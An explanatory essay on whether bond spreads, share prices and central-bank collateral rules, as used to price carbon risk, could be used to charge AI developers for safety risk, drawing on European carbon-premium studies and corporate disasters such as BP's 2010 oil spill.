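# Pricing AI safety risk in bond and share markets: does the climate-risk method carry over?

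## What a bond spread measures, and the proposal to add AI safety to it

Companies raise money from investors mainly by selling shares, which make the buyer a part-owner, and by borrowing, often by selling bonds. The return a company has to offer for that money is its cost of capital. Investors demand a higher return when they see a greater risk of losing their money.

Some climate-finance specialists want to use that demand to influence companies. Under their proposal, lenders would include climate risk in the price of debt, so companies with high greenhouse-gas emissions, the issuers of "brown bonds", would pay more to borrow. In Portfolio Institutional's *Sustainability and debt*, Richardson of Anthropocene, a group that makes this case to bond investors, argues that oil and gas companies would probably drill less if their long-term debt cost more.

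The same argument can apply to artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that deploys unsafe systems would pay more for its capital than a careful one, and investors would tell the two apart with a safety rating, an outside assessment that grades how well a developer prevents serious harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" that would work much as credit ratings do in debt markets, so that safer laboratories pay less for capital. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) use methods from climate finance and ask investors to differentiate between technology companies by the risks they pose to society. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), among others, already gives developers letter grades. The proposal still needs a way to turn a grade into an interest rate, which depends on what makes up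 the interest rate on a bond.

### From yield to spread

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. A company that issues one receives a sum now, pays interest on it (the coupon) and repays the sum on a fixed date (the maturity). The bond's price changes as investors trade it. The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys at today's price and receives every payment, so it rises when the price falls. A one-year bond due to pay $105 yields 5% at a price of $100. If bad news pushes the price down to $99, a new buyer earns about 6.1%. The company still owes $105, so the higher yield doesn't raise its interest costs until it borrows again.

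A company's bond spread is the yield on its bond minus the yield on a government bond of the same length. Even a government that will certainly repay has to offer some yield, so subtracting that yield leaves the extra yearly interest the company pays because it is not a government. Investors measure spreads in basis points, each one hundredth of a percentage point.

Two quantities set the floor under the spread. The default probability is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a stated period, usually a year. The recovery rate is the share of what they are owed that lenders still get back after a default. Together they give a simple formula:

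**spread = yearly default probability × (1 − recovery rate) + a premium for bearing the risk**

The first term is the expected loss, which follows from a break-even condition. Suppose a government bond yields *r*, a company bond yields *y*, and the company defaults with probability *p*, in which case lenders recover a share *R* of what they are owed. A lender who cares only about the average outcome needs (1 + *y*) × [1 − *p*(1 − *R*)] to equal 1 + *r*. When *r*, *y* and *p* are small, *y* − *r* is roughly *p*(1 − *R*).

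Most lenders base their estimate of *p* on a credit rating, which is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs down from AAA. Grades of BBB- and above are investment grade, and BB+ and below are speculative grade. According to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), bankers for both AI developers were pressing for investment-grade ratings to reach the main corporate bond market.

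Amato and Remolona (2003), in *The credit spread puzzle*, compared the spreads on US corporate bonds with the losses expected from default records. The table gives their averages for bonds with three to five years to maturity, from January 1997 to August 2003.

| Rating | Spread (basis points) | Expected yearly loss (basis points) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 64 | 0.2 | 68% |
| AA | 71 | 1.4 | 60% |
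| A | 103 | 2.8 | 61% |
| BBB | 171 | 20 | 49% |
| BB | 365 | 127 | 39% |
| B | 692 | 401 | 38% |

At BBB the spread was more than eight times the expected loss. Taxes explain part of the gap, as does the cost of trading bonds that few people buy and sell. Amato and Remolona put most weight on the fact that a lender can lose a large part of a loan but can never make a matching gain, so good luck on one bond does not offset bad luck on another. In their example of a $3 million portfolio of 100 bonds, each borrower had a 0.5% chance of default and lenders recovered half after a default. The expected loss was $7,500, but the chance of losing $45,000 or more exceeded 1%. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) found that the median premium for carrying this risk, per unit of expected loss, varied more than tenfold over time.

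### What a ruinous accident would add

Suppose an AI developer faces a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that bankrupts it, on top of the ordinary risks of business failure, and that its lenders would then recover 40% of their money. The expected annual loss is 0.5% × 60%, or 0.30%, so lenders should ask for 30 basis points more, before any premium. On $60 billion of debt, that comes to $180 million a year. Debt of that size is realistic for the industry. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) covers a proposed $60 billion deal for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

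An expected loss of 30 basis points is small beside a spread of 171, but it is more than the 20 basis points that a typical BBB bond in Amato and Remolona's data carried from all causes combined. A developer with this one hazard and no other weakness would already fall between BBB and BB by expected loss.

If the market scaled up the accident risk as it has scaled up default risk in general, the premium would raise the charge from 30 basis points to about 86 at the BB ratio and about 255 at the BBB ratio, or between $520 million and $1.5 billion a year. Those figures are probably too high, because the historical spreads include taxes and trading costs that an accident risk would not change. Some premium is still likely. AI Frontiers points out that a severe AI incident would probably also lower the share prices of other AI companies, so investors would take the loss while their other holdings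 were falling too.

The developer pays the extra interest only on new bonds and on loans with an adjustable rate. Dong (2026), in a Chinese-language report on Anthropic's share prospectus, describes a $15 billion credit line on which Anthropic would pay 75 basis points over a benchmark rate if its credit rating were A, and 125 if it were BBB-. If Anthropic drew the whole line, the lower rating would add $75 million a year in interest. Lenders could tie the rate to a safety rating in the same way.

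The weak point of the example is the 0.5%. Rating agencies draw on decades of defaults, and insurers draw on a loss history, the record of past claims from which they estimate future ones. No such record exists for ruinous AI accidents. Climate risk poses a similar difficulty, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has built a substitute for the missing data. As Broeders and Gybas (2026), in *Climate factors*, explain, the ECB now gives a score to each company bond that banks pledge to it when they borrow. The score is the product of three numbers:

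- the fall in asset values that a sudden shift to a low-carbon economy would cause in the company's sector;
- the company's own exposure, judged from its emissions, its targets and the quality of its disclosures;
- the square root of the years the bond has left to run.

The ECB then converts the score into a modest discount. In the authors' example, a bank that could previously borrow €90 against a bond worth €100 can now borrow €88.

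A safety rating could take the place of emissions and targets in that score, but it would not supply a default probability. Broeders and Gybas stress that their factors measure how far a bond's market value might fall, not whether the issuer will repay. A developer's grade of B or D has the same limitation. It ranks developers by safety, but the formula needs a yearly probability of ruin. At 40% recovery, a probability of 0.1% for the lower-graded developer implies a spread of 6 basis points, while 2% implies 120.

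### Why shareholders and lenders see the same hazard differently

The economist Robert Merton's 1974 model treats shares and debt as two claims on the same pool of assets. Merton explains it for lay readers in *A Model Mind* (Mitchell 2004). Shares resemble a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. When the debt falls due, the shareholders can in effect buy the company from its lenders by repaying them. If the company is worth less than the debt, they walk away, since limited liability means they lose at most what they invested. A lender's claim is worth the same as a safe loan minus the value of a guarantee that the lender has in effect given on the company's assets.

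In a hypothetical case, a developer owes $60 billion at the end of the year. If it tests its systems carefully, it will be worth $100 billion, of which lenders receive $60 billion and shareholders $40 billion. If it rushes, it has an even chance of being worth $150 billion or $30 billion. Rushing lowers its average value to $90 billion, but shareholders gain. They receive either $90 billion or nothing, an average of $45 billion, which is $5 billion more than with careful testing. Lenders receive either $60 billion or $30 billion, also an average of $45 billion, which is $15 billion less.

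Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that an owner could promise a safe project, sell bonds on the strength of that promise and then switch to a risky one. Lenders who expect the switch will pay less for the bonds from the start, so even a company that intends to keep its promise pays more to borrow. A developer that could prove it had not switched would borrow more cheaply, which gives a safety rating a commercial use that does not depend on altruism.

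The incentive to gamble with lenders' money is strong only when debt is large relative to the company's value. Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026) applied three Merton-type models to eight dominant US technology companies and found balance-sheet debt equal to only 0.2% to 6.8% on its measure of leverage. Off-balance-sheet commitments raised the debt burden by nearly 150% on average, but from a low base. In companies like these, the losses from an accident would fall on shareholders first. For a developer with shares worth $600 billion and debt of $60 billion, a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin costs shareholders $3 billion a year in expectation, and lenders $180 million. A safety rating that investors believed would therefore move far more money through the share price than through the spread. However, the share price also rises with whatever the developer gains by moving fast, and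 that gain can come from a dangerous product. Lenders get no part of it. They look at the cash available for repayment because, as GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* observes of Anthropic and OpenAI, a company can't repay debt with a high share valuation.

### Which harms can reach the price

Both the spread and the share price respond to losses for the company's investors. An AI system could do a great deal of damage that falls on other people instead, so it helps to divide harm by who bears it.

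Some harm from AI costs the developer money through court damages, fines, repairs and lost customers. These losses reduce the money available to investors, so they belong in the formula. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar writing for LawAI, argues that ordinary compensation can make developers bear risks small enough to insure. For these harms, the price of capital can work as the proposal intends, provided the courts hold developers responsible.

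**Harm others bear.** The spread stops rising with the harm if the law assigns the developer no liability, or once the damages exceed everything the developer owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. With a 0.5% annual chance of ruin and no recovery, lenders' expected loss is 50 basis points, or $300 million a year on $60 billion of debt, whether the accident costs the public $700 billion or $7 trillion. By comparison, a 0.5% annual chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $5 billion a year. Jensen and Meckling remark that limited liability shifts risk without removing it. Lenders can charge for the part that shifts to them, but the people an accident injures never agreed to bear the risk and aren't paid for it. Insurance lets prices reflect somewhat more of the harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions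 of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that far larger ones are nearly uninsurable. A commentary in Lawfare proposes to go further by making frontier AI companies jointly liable for damages that one of them cannot pay.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) notes that even governments are judgment-proof in the face of existential risks. A lender gains nothing from a claim that falls due after human extinction. The spread, which is the gap between company and government bond yields, also excludes this risk, since extinction would end payments on government bonds as surely as on company bonds. Fear of extinction might raise both yields, but it would not change the gap between them.

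### Warning investors or charging the developer

People who want risk in the price of capital usually aim either to warn investors about their own possible losses or to make the company bear the cost of harm to others, and they often speak as if these aims were the same. *Pricing of transition risks is essential*, by the Dutch central bank (DNB), gives both reasons within a few lines. High emitters face transition risk, the risk that new laws, lawsuits or changed demand will make a harmful business less profitable, so lenders want higher interest as compensation. The extra interest gives companies a reason to cut emissions. DNB estimates that high emitters in Europe pay over 40 basis points more to borrow, but *Do carbon emissions affect the cost of capital?* (Kim and Pouget, 2025) finds no average effect in the corporate bonds it studies.

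The aims coincide when the company that causes the harm also pays for it, but one can be met without the other. GlobalCapital's *Pricing in climate change cannot solve it* discusses research by two London universities on government bonds from 1997 to 2016. Developing countries vulnerable to climate change paid on average 117 basis points more than comparable countries with less climate risk. That premium may be an accurate warning to lenders, but the places that floods and droughts will hit pay it, whoever produced the emissions. Similarly, a hospital or a power company could pay more to borrow because AI-assisted attackers threaten it, while the developer of the model pays nothing extra.

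Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, see investors' scrutiny as one of several market tools for AI safety, but their formula for valuing an AI investment leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. The formula takes the expected private return and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. An investor who did add harm to others could lose business to competitors. If the developer's accident risk justifies 30 basis points and a conscientious lender asks for 100, another lender can offer 40 and win the loan. Richardson's argument about oil companies therefore depends on many investors acting together.

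Liability law can turn some of the harm a company does to others into a loss for the company, up to the amount of damages a court can actually collect. An investor who cares only about money then has reason to charge for that risk. Without such a law, extra interest would still penalise an unsafe developer, but the money would go to its lenders, not to the people harmed.

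## Carbon emissions and the cost of borrowing in Europe

Europe is the best place to test the climate method because large companies there report their emissions, and many need a permit for every tonne they release. They get the permits through the EU Emissions Trading System, in which governments cap total emissions and companies buy and sell the right to emit. An investor can estimate a company's carbon cost in euros by multiplying its emissions in tonnes by an expected permit price. Investors can't do the same calculation for an AI developer, because its safety record has no comparable unit or price.

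### The Dutch bond studies

*The European Carbon Bond Premium*, by Broeders, de Jonge and Rijsbergen (2024) of the Dutch central bank, uses monthly data from January 2016 to December 2022 on 1,751 bonds from 368 non-financial companies in the euro area. It excludes banks, which emit little and borrow heavily, along with unrated bonds and bonds with less than a year to maturity. The average spread was 149 basis points.

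They were looking for the carbon premium, the extra return that investors demand from high emitters, other things equal. To hold other things equal they used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate influence of each of several factors on an outcome:

**spread = β × ln(emissions a year earlier) + controls + company, rating and month effects + error**

The controls are the company's five-year default probability, the volatility of its shares, and features of the bond such as its age, size, coupon and trading costs. The company effects account for anything about a company that stays constant, the month effects for events that move all bonds together, and the rating effects for the usual spread at each credit grade. Emissions enter as a logarithm, so β measures the effect of a proportional change. Doubling emissions adds β × 0.693 to the spread.

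| Emissions counted | β (standard error) | Added spread when emissions double (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: the company's own furnaces, vehicles and plants | 5.25 (0.93) | 3.6 |
| Scope 2: generation of the electricity it buys | 3.05 (1.39) | 2.1 |
| Scopes 1 and 2 together | 9.54 (2.13) | 6.6 |

The authors excluded Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, because those figures come mostly from models that differ widely.

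The premium rose sharply late in the period, which the averages do not show. Until about 2020 it was negative or indistinguishable from zero, but by early 2022 a doubling of emissions added 13.9 basis points. The gap of over 40 basis points that DNB reports between high and low emitters opened in the same period, for both short and long bonds. *European Corporate Bonds Reflect Heightened Climate Transition Risk Pricing* (2024), a policy brief by the same three economists, gives a similar figure of almost 49 basis points by 2022 for an increase of one standard deviation in log emissions. Dividing the brief's full-period estimate of 23 basis points by the β of 9.54 implies that one standard deviation is about 2.4 log units, or roughly eleven times the emissions.

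The larger figure, 49 basis points, extrapolates from modest changes within companies to the gap between very different businesses. Because each company has its own effect in the regression, β reflects how a company's spread moved as its own emissions changed, and few companies multiply their emissions by eleven. The estimates are also probably less precise than the standard errors suggest, because all of a company's bonds share one emissions figure but the standard errors allow for correlated errors only within each bond. However, the full effect of emissions on borrowing costs may be larger than the reported premium, because controlling for default probability and credit rating removes any carbon risk that those measures already include.

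*Funding the Fittest* (Boermans, Bun and van der Straten, 2024), a companion study of 3,313 bonds worldwide between 2016 and 2021, found the discount for companies that invest in cutting emissions. An increase of one standard deviation in emission intensity (emissions per dollar of revenue), about 490 tonnes per million dollars, went with a spread 48.4 basis points higher. When the share of a company's patents that covered climate technology rose by one standard deviation, or 1.8 percentage points, the spread fell by 13.6 basis points for a company of average intensity. General patenting or investment did not explain the result. The discount was larger on bonds close to maturity, which the paper attributes to the issuer's more urgent need to refinance.

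A patent is evidence of effort but does not reduce emissions. Still, bond investors seem to distinguish between two equally polluting companies when one is visibly preparing to change. To use a safety rating, investors would have to make a similar distinction between AI developers with equally capable systems.

### Smaller gaps in bank loans

Most European companies borrow from banks, and the differences in borrowing costs are smaller on bank loans. *Climate risk, bank lending and monetary policy*, an ECB working paper by Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, matches the euro area's register of company loans from September 2018 to December 2022 with the emissions of listed companies, again measured relative to revenue. The average loan spread was 151 basis points.

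| Difference in interest rate (basis points) | Simple average | Controls for lending bank and month | Added controls for industry, country and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for high emissions | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Discount for a published emissions target | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Premium for high default probability | not given | 3 | 2 |

The simple average for emissions compares the dirtiest quarter of companies with the cleanest. The other two columns show premiums for companies at the 90th percentile of emissions or default probability, and their climate estimates also hold default probability constant. Much of the gap in the simple average therefore came from other differences between clean and dirty companies.

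Even a premium of 4 basis points slightly exceeds what the same banks charged for a high default probability, partly because these loan rates respond so weakly to measured risk. The banks' own estimates of default were almost unrelated to emissions, with a correlation of 0.007. Altavilla and colleagues suggest this is because the estimates cover only the next year, and because a bank that added climate risk to them might have to hold more capital. Lenders apparently added the carbon charge outside their default models. They could add a charge for AI safety in the same way, before the models include it.

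Companies got a bigger discount for publishing targets than for having low emissions, especially if they were among the heaviest emitters. Companies with targets emitted about twice as much per dollar of revenue as those without. The discount could reward empty promises, although Altavilla and colleagues cite research by Bolton and Kacperczyk showing that companies reduced emissions after announcing targets. SFL, a Dutch sustainable-finance group, reported later estimates from the same project from a December 2025 webinar. The emissions premium was 4 to 10 basis points and the target discount was 16.

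Official scrutiny on its own seems to have had little effect on how banks price emissions. In 2021–22 the ECB ran a climate stress test, which estimates how banks would fare under a climate-related shock. *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) compared new loans by banks that took part with new loans by banks that did not, to see whether the tested banks' rates became more sensitive to emissions afterwards. On average, that sensitivity changed only slightly.

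### Turning a policy scenario into a default probability

A regression needs a history of prices, so the economists Stefano Battiston and Irene Monasterolo designed a different method for a risk that has barely shown up in past prices or defaults. They call its result the "climate spread". They start with two scenarios from models of the energy system and the economy, one in which present policies continue and one in which governments impose a strict climate policy, causing some sectors to lose sales and others to gain. They then convert the difference in a sector's output between the two scenarios into a shock to the value of a company in that sector.

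The rest follows the logic of Merton's model. Suppose a company has assets *A* and debts *L*, ordinary business luck changes the value of its assets by a fraction η, and the policy changes it by a further fraction ξ. The company defaults if

**A × (1 + ξ + η) < L**

A hypothetical company has assets of €100 million and debts of €60 million. Without the policy, it defaults only if bad luck destroys more than 40% of its assets. If yearly gains and losses from luck follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16%, the chance of that is about 0.6%. If the policy cuts the value of the assets by 5%, a further loss of 35% of their original value is enough to cause default, and the chance rises to about 1.4%. At a 40% recovery rate, this increase adds about 49 basis points to the spread.

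The calculation uses a company's balance sheet, the ordinary ups and downs of its business and an assumed policy in place of the missing record of past climate defaults. The 49 basis points apply only if the policy is introduced. An investor who gives it a 30% chance would charge about 15 basis points, but the model does not estimate that probability.

Analysts can calculate the policy shock from a company's emissions in tonnes and an expected carbon price. A company that emits two million tonnes a year would pay €100 million more if the permit price rose by €50, less whatever it passes on to customers or receives in free permits. Analysts may disagree about the price rise, but they can check the company's emissions. They could use the same equation for a damages award against an AI developer or the forced withdrawal of its product, but they would have to assume the size of the loss.

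### Expected policy or harm to others

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever a company releases it, and it was no more harmful in 2022 than in 2018. If investors were charging companies for that damage, the premium should have been fairly steady across time and place. In the Dutch data, the premium was absent for years and then rose quickly. The EU had announced its Green Deal in December 2019 and followed it with stricter climate laws, while permit prices began a long climb in March 2020. The euro-area premium was also almost twice what Xia and Zulaica, whose method the Dutch study adopted, had found for US bonds.

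This pattern fits expected policy much better than it fits a charge for harm to others. Broeders and colleagues plotted the bond premium beside the permit price, and both started rising in early 2020, although they stress that this doesn't prove one caused the other. Courts may have contributed too. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the ruling in 2024.

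Covid-19 reached Europe in the same months, which complicates the timing. The regression's month effects absorb shocks that hit all companies equally, but the pandemic hit airlines and oil producers harder than software firms. DNB accepts that the pandemic or other economic developments may have influenced the premium.

Some of the premium may also reflect investors' values. Altavilla and colleagues found that banks with a public climate commitment charged high emitters more than other banks did, and gave larger discounts to borrowers with emissions targets. Expected policy alone would not obviously explain this difference, because two banks lending to the same borrower face the same future carbon price. Committed banks may care about emissions for their own sake or fear for their reputation, but they may also pay closer attention to climate law. Xia and Zulaica found that the US premium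 was unrelated to default probability, so it could reflect either values or risks that the usual measures miss.

Expected policy is the best single explanation for the link between carbon emissions and borrowing costs in Europe. The evidence for it comes from when and where the link appears, and no experiment has confirmed it. For AI, this explanation implies that investors would charge unsafe developers higher interest rates mainly when they expect laws that make those developers pay.

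### The dispute over shares

The existence of a carbon premium is more controversial in the stock market. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (2021) that US companies with higher total emissions had earned higher share returns, even after allowing for size and other known influences. They interpreted the higher returns as compensation to investors for bearing transition risk.

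Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, questioned the data. Many companies do not disclose their emissions, so data vendors estimate them, largely from a company's size and industry. The researchers found a link between emissions and returns when they used the estimated figures, but not when they used the disclosed ones. The link also disappeared when they divided emissions by sales. Bolton and Kacperczyk answered that investors are unlikely to think about transition risk per dollar of sales, since a company's emissions can rise quickly while its emissions per dollar fall, if sales rise faster.

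Shaojun Zhang (2025), in *Carbon Returns across the Globe*, pointed out that emissions tend to rise with sales and that companies publish them many months late. A researcher who matches this year's share returns with this year's emissions is therefore using good news about sales that investors did not yet have. When Zhang allowed for the delay, high emitters in the US had earned lower returns than low emitters, and the difference between them worldwide was no longer significant.

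Low past returns do not rule out a premium, because a growing premium pushes prices down. Take a share expected to pay €6 a year forever. Investors who require a 6% return will pay €100 for it. If they come to see more carbon risk and require 6.5%, they will pay about €92. Existing owners lose about 8% as the premium appears, and only later buyers earn the higher return. Researchers who study share returns therefore have trouble telling a new premium from no premium. Bond researchers have an advantage because they can observe the yield that buyers demand at any date.

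The objections still apply in part to bonds. The Dutch study uses total tonnes and some vendor estimates, a combination that Aswani and co-authors distrust, though it includes only estimates in which the vendor had fairly high confidence. It also uses emissions from a year earlier, which reduces the problem that Zhang identified. Boermans and colleagues measured emissions relative to revenue and still found a premium. However, Kim and Pouget found no average effect in corporate bonds. Duan and co-authors found that US bonds of carbon-intensive companies earned lower returns, and concluded that investors had been slow to react to what emissions indicate about a company's later performance.

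Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how markets price carbon emissions, even though companies measure emissions in a common unit. They have struggled even with basic choices, such as whether to divide emissions by sales. AI safety ratings would involve more such choices, as ESG ratings already do, and ESG agencies often disagree about the same company.

### Central banks step in

Two central banks have tried to put climate risk into bond markets directly. Between 2016 and 2022 the Bank of England bought corporate bonds to support the economy. In November 2021 it began to favour companies with better climate records within each sector, according to its *Greening our Corporate Bond Purchase Scheme (CBPS)*. It scored each company on its emission intensity, its past reductions, its climate disclosures and whether it had a verified target. It would pay a higher maximum price at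 its regular auctions for the bonds of companies with good scores.

Noss and Gill (2026), in *Putting a Price on Disclosure*, describe research on 134 of the issuers, which found that the tilt lowered the spreads of favoured companies by 0.3 to 1.7 basis points. Prices moved only on the days when the Bank was buying, not when it announced the policy. Noss and Gill say this was because the Bank published neither its scores for individual companies nor the prices attached to them, so investors couldn't work out in advance which bonds would gain.

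Companies that had published climate disclosures and set targets gained most consistently. Companies with low emission intensity or a good record of past cuts showed little sign of gaining, even though the Bank scored those too. Investors apparently guessed the hidden scores from the information that was easiest to see. Gill works for CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures and so has an interest in showing that disclosure benefits companies, but the finding agrees with the large discount for targets in bank loans. If AI investors behaved similarly, a published safety policy could benefit a developer more than a good record of preventing harm.

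The test was short, because the Bank decided in February 2022 to stop replacing bonds as they matured and had disposed of all its holdings by April 2024. It has since turned to collateral, the assets that banks pledge when they borrow from it. CETEx's *Climate-related risks and the future of collateral frameworks* reports that the Bank planned to stop accepting bonds from companies with thermal-coal mining revenue from 31 October 2026.

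The ECB has also acted through collateral. Its climate factor, the discount described by Broeders and Gybas, took effect on 15 June 2026 as planned. The score behind it, *u*, is the product of a sector part, a company part and a maturity part. Serrano Rodriguez, Barmes and Niño Corredor (2026), in *Climate and collateral*, set out how the ECB turns *u* into a discount:

**climate factor = a + (1 − a) × e^(−b × u), where b = ln(1 + 1/median score)**

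The ECB multiplies a bond's collateral value, after its ordinary discounts, by this factor, which cannot fall below *a*. In July 2026 the ECB (2026) set the largest possible reduction at 5%, so *a* is 0.95. If the median score were 1, a bond with that score would have a factor of 0.975 and lose 2.5% of its collateral value. A bond with a score of 3 would lose about 4.4%.

The shock to each sector comes from a stress test in which investors suddenly sell carbon-intensive assets. In the milder of the two adverse scenarios, output in the worst-hit sectors falls by up to 8%. The harsher scenario adds a general economic downturn and more than doubles the shock in many sectors. The ECB has not specified which scenario it uses, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores exactly.

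Multiplying the factor's company, sector and maturity parts has some odd effects. Serrano Rodriguez and colleagues approximated the factor for 2,488 bonds, using a commercial emissions score in place of the ECB's unpublished one. In their version, green bonds, which finance environmental projects, can receive slightly larger discounts than ordinary bonds because they tend to have longer maturities. The property sector suffers no shock, so every property company scores zero and gets no discount, however much it emits. The researchers suggest adding the company and sector parts before multiplying by maturity, so that a zero in one can't cancel the other. An AI safety score would have the same flaw if it multiplied a developer's precautions by an estimate of the danger in its line of business, because precautions would not affect the score wherever that estimate was zero.

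The climate factor can have only a small effect on companies' borrowing costs. A bond's issuer pays the same interest as before, and its costs would rise only if banks became less willing to hold its bonds. Non-financial corporate bonds make up less than 2% of the collateral that banks pledge, and GlobalCapital's *ECB’s virtue signalling on climate is better than nothing* predicts no meaningful change in spreads. The ECB intends to extend the factor to some company loans, which are a much larger share of collateral, but not before the end of 2027. Software companies generally receive small discounts, because the factor measures only their exposure to the low-carbon transition.

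### Whether dearer capital changes conduct

The brown-bond proposal assumes that companies will do less harm if they pay more for capital, but Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that high-emitting companies' environmental performance got worse when their financing became more expensive. Cheaper financing for companies that were already green brought little improvement, since an insurer, for example, has few emissions to cut.

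The proposed mechanism is that existing dirty plants bring in cash soon, while cleaner ones cost money now and pay off later. A higher cost of capital reduces the value of distant income most. Suppose a cleaner plant costs €100 million and will return €200 million in ten years. If a company's capital costs 6% a year, that return is worth €112 million today, so the company builds the plant. At 8%, the return is worth only €93 million, so the company keeps running the old plant. An AI developer short of money might likewise release a system early and postpone research on its safety.

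Effects of that size require a large change in financing costs. The Dutch premium of 13.9 basis points would raise the company's rate from 6% to about 6.14%, and the future income would still be worth €110 million. A premium that small would not lead a brown company to raise its emissions, and it is probably too small to make the company cut them.

One reply to Hartzmark and Shue is that the effect depends on how lenders set the interest rate. A higher rate leaves a company with less money and no new reason to cut emissions, unless cutting them lowers the rate. European lenders seem to give modest discounts for targets and green patents, but neither proves that emissions have fallen.

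Refusing credit may also work differently from raising its price. In *Can Finance Save the World?*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallee (2022) found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants if they relied on banks that had adopted policies against lending to them.

Evidence on investment is harder to interpret. *Corporate cost of debt in the low‑carbon transition* estimates that climate policies, acting through bank lending, reduce investment by about 11% at companies with high emission intensity. The climate benefits if the cancelled projects were new coal plants, but it may not if they were replacements for old equipment. Tighter credit could also cut green investment, since research by Accetturo and co-authors, cited by Boermans and colleagues, shows that small Italian companies make much more of it when credit is easier to get.

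Shareholders who sell on principle have even less influence, according to Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen's *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others have to hold more of them and want a higher return for doing so. But the extra return is small because most shares are close substitutes for one another. With socially motivated investors holding about 2% of stock-market wealth, Berk and van Binsbergen estimate the effect on the cost of capital at 0.44 basis points. Such investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to change it by a full percentage point.

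Their critics doubt that shares are such close substitutes. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen, 2021) estimated that moving a dollar from bonds into shares raises the value of the stock market by about five dollars, far more than standard models predict. Many funds have fixed rules about what they hold and do not buy when others sell. The estimate is for the market as a whole, but if buyers of individual shares are as unresponsive, divestment would have a larger effect than 0.44 basis points.

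The calculation by Berk and van Binsbergen covers only investors who act on their values, and it sets no upper bound on what investors charge for financial risk. The Dutch premium for a doubling of emissions is about thirty times as large as their figure. The comparison is loose because bonds and shares are different markets, but it supports the view that expected policy explains more of the Dutch premium than investors' values do.

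Companies can also avoid the charge by changing lenders. Altiorem's *Too-big-to-strand* summarises research on fossil-fuel companies whose reserves could lose their value under stricter climate policy. Bond investors charged for that risk, but banks making large shared loans did not, and companies more exposed to it moved from bonds to bank loans. Sastry and co-authors found that banks with net-zero commitments did not reduce lending to the sectors they had promised to decarbonise. Altavilla and colleagues describe a study by Laeven and Popov, which found that when governments introduced carbon taxes, domestic banks lent more to coal, oil and gas companies abroad.

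Even if a company cannot avoid the premium, extra emissions add much less to its interest bill than to its permit costs. Suppose a company with €2 billion of debt doubles its emissions from one million tonnes to two million. At the 2022 premium, its interest bill would rise by about €2.8 million a year once it had refinanced all its bonds, or €2.80 for each extra tonne. At a permit price of €80, permits for the extra tonnes would cost €80 million.

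## Companies whose disasters reached their lenders

Carbon costs build up gradually, but the costs of a ruinous AI accident would probably come all at once, like those of an oil spill or a nuclear meltdown, and the total would be unclear for months. The oil company BP, the Japanese utility TEPCO, the Californian utility PG&E and the credit bureau Equifax have all faced sudden costs of this kind.

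Credit default swaps make some of these companies' borrowing costs easy to follow. A lender pays a yearly fee for a swap, which compensates the lender if the borrower defaults. At a price of 220 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $220,000 a year. The price usually stays close to the spread on the borrower's bonds, because both are compensation for bearing the same default risk.

| Company | Disaster | Swap price just before (basis points) | Highest swap price (basis points) | Credit rating |
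|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Gulf of Mexico oil spill, April 2010 | 43 | 690 | From AA to A |
| TEPCO | Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | 40 | 1,762 | Down to B+ |
| PG&E | Wildfires, 2017 and 2018 | – | – | From BBB- to B in one day, then bankruptcy |
| Equifax | Data breach, 2017 | – | – | Unchanged, but with a negative outlook |

### BP and Equifax could pay

BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The price of credit default swaps on BP's debt did not indicate the danger beforehand. Energia.gr reported a price of 43 basis points in early April and only 51 in early May, two weeks after the explosion. At a 40% recovery rate, 43 basis points implies a yearly default probability of at most about 0.7% from all causes.

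The cost of insuring BP's debt climbed as investors realised how much the company might owe. On 1 June BP admitted that its latest attempt to stop the leak had failed, and the US attorney general promised a criminal investigation. Barr's *BP* (2010) reports that the cost rose 79% that day. Euromoney's *Deals of the year 2010* gives a peak of 690 basis points for five years of cover and 1,100 for one year. One-year cover is normally cheaper than five-year cover, so the reversal suggests that investors feared a default within months. The rating agency Standard & Poor's had announced a cut from AA to AA- in *BP PLC Long Term Rating Lowered To AA On Prolonged Oil Spill* (2010), and BP's *Form 6-K* (2010) records a further cut to A on 17 June.

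BP did not default after its 2010 oil spill. It promised $20 billion to a claims fund, suspended a dividend that had cost it $10.5 billion in 2009, and sold assets. Its share price fell 47.7% between 21 April and 16 June, according to *BP oil spill “frightening reminder” of tail risk, say analysts*. By October it was able to sell $3.5 billion of new bonds, with coupons of 3.125% and 4.5%. BP (2016) put the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax and $44.0 billion after tax. The difference is mostly tax that BP no longer had to pay, so governments bore more than a quarter of the cost and shareholders bore most of the rest.

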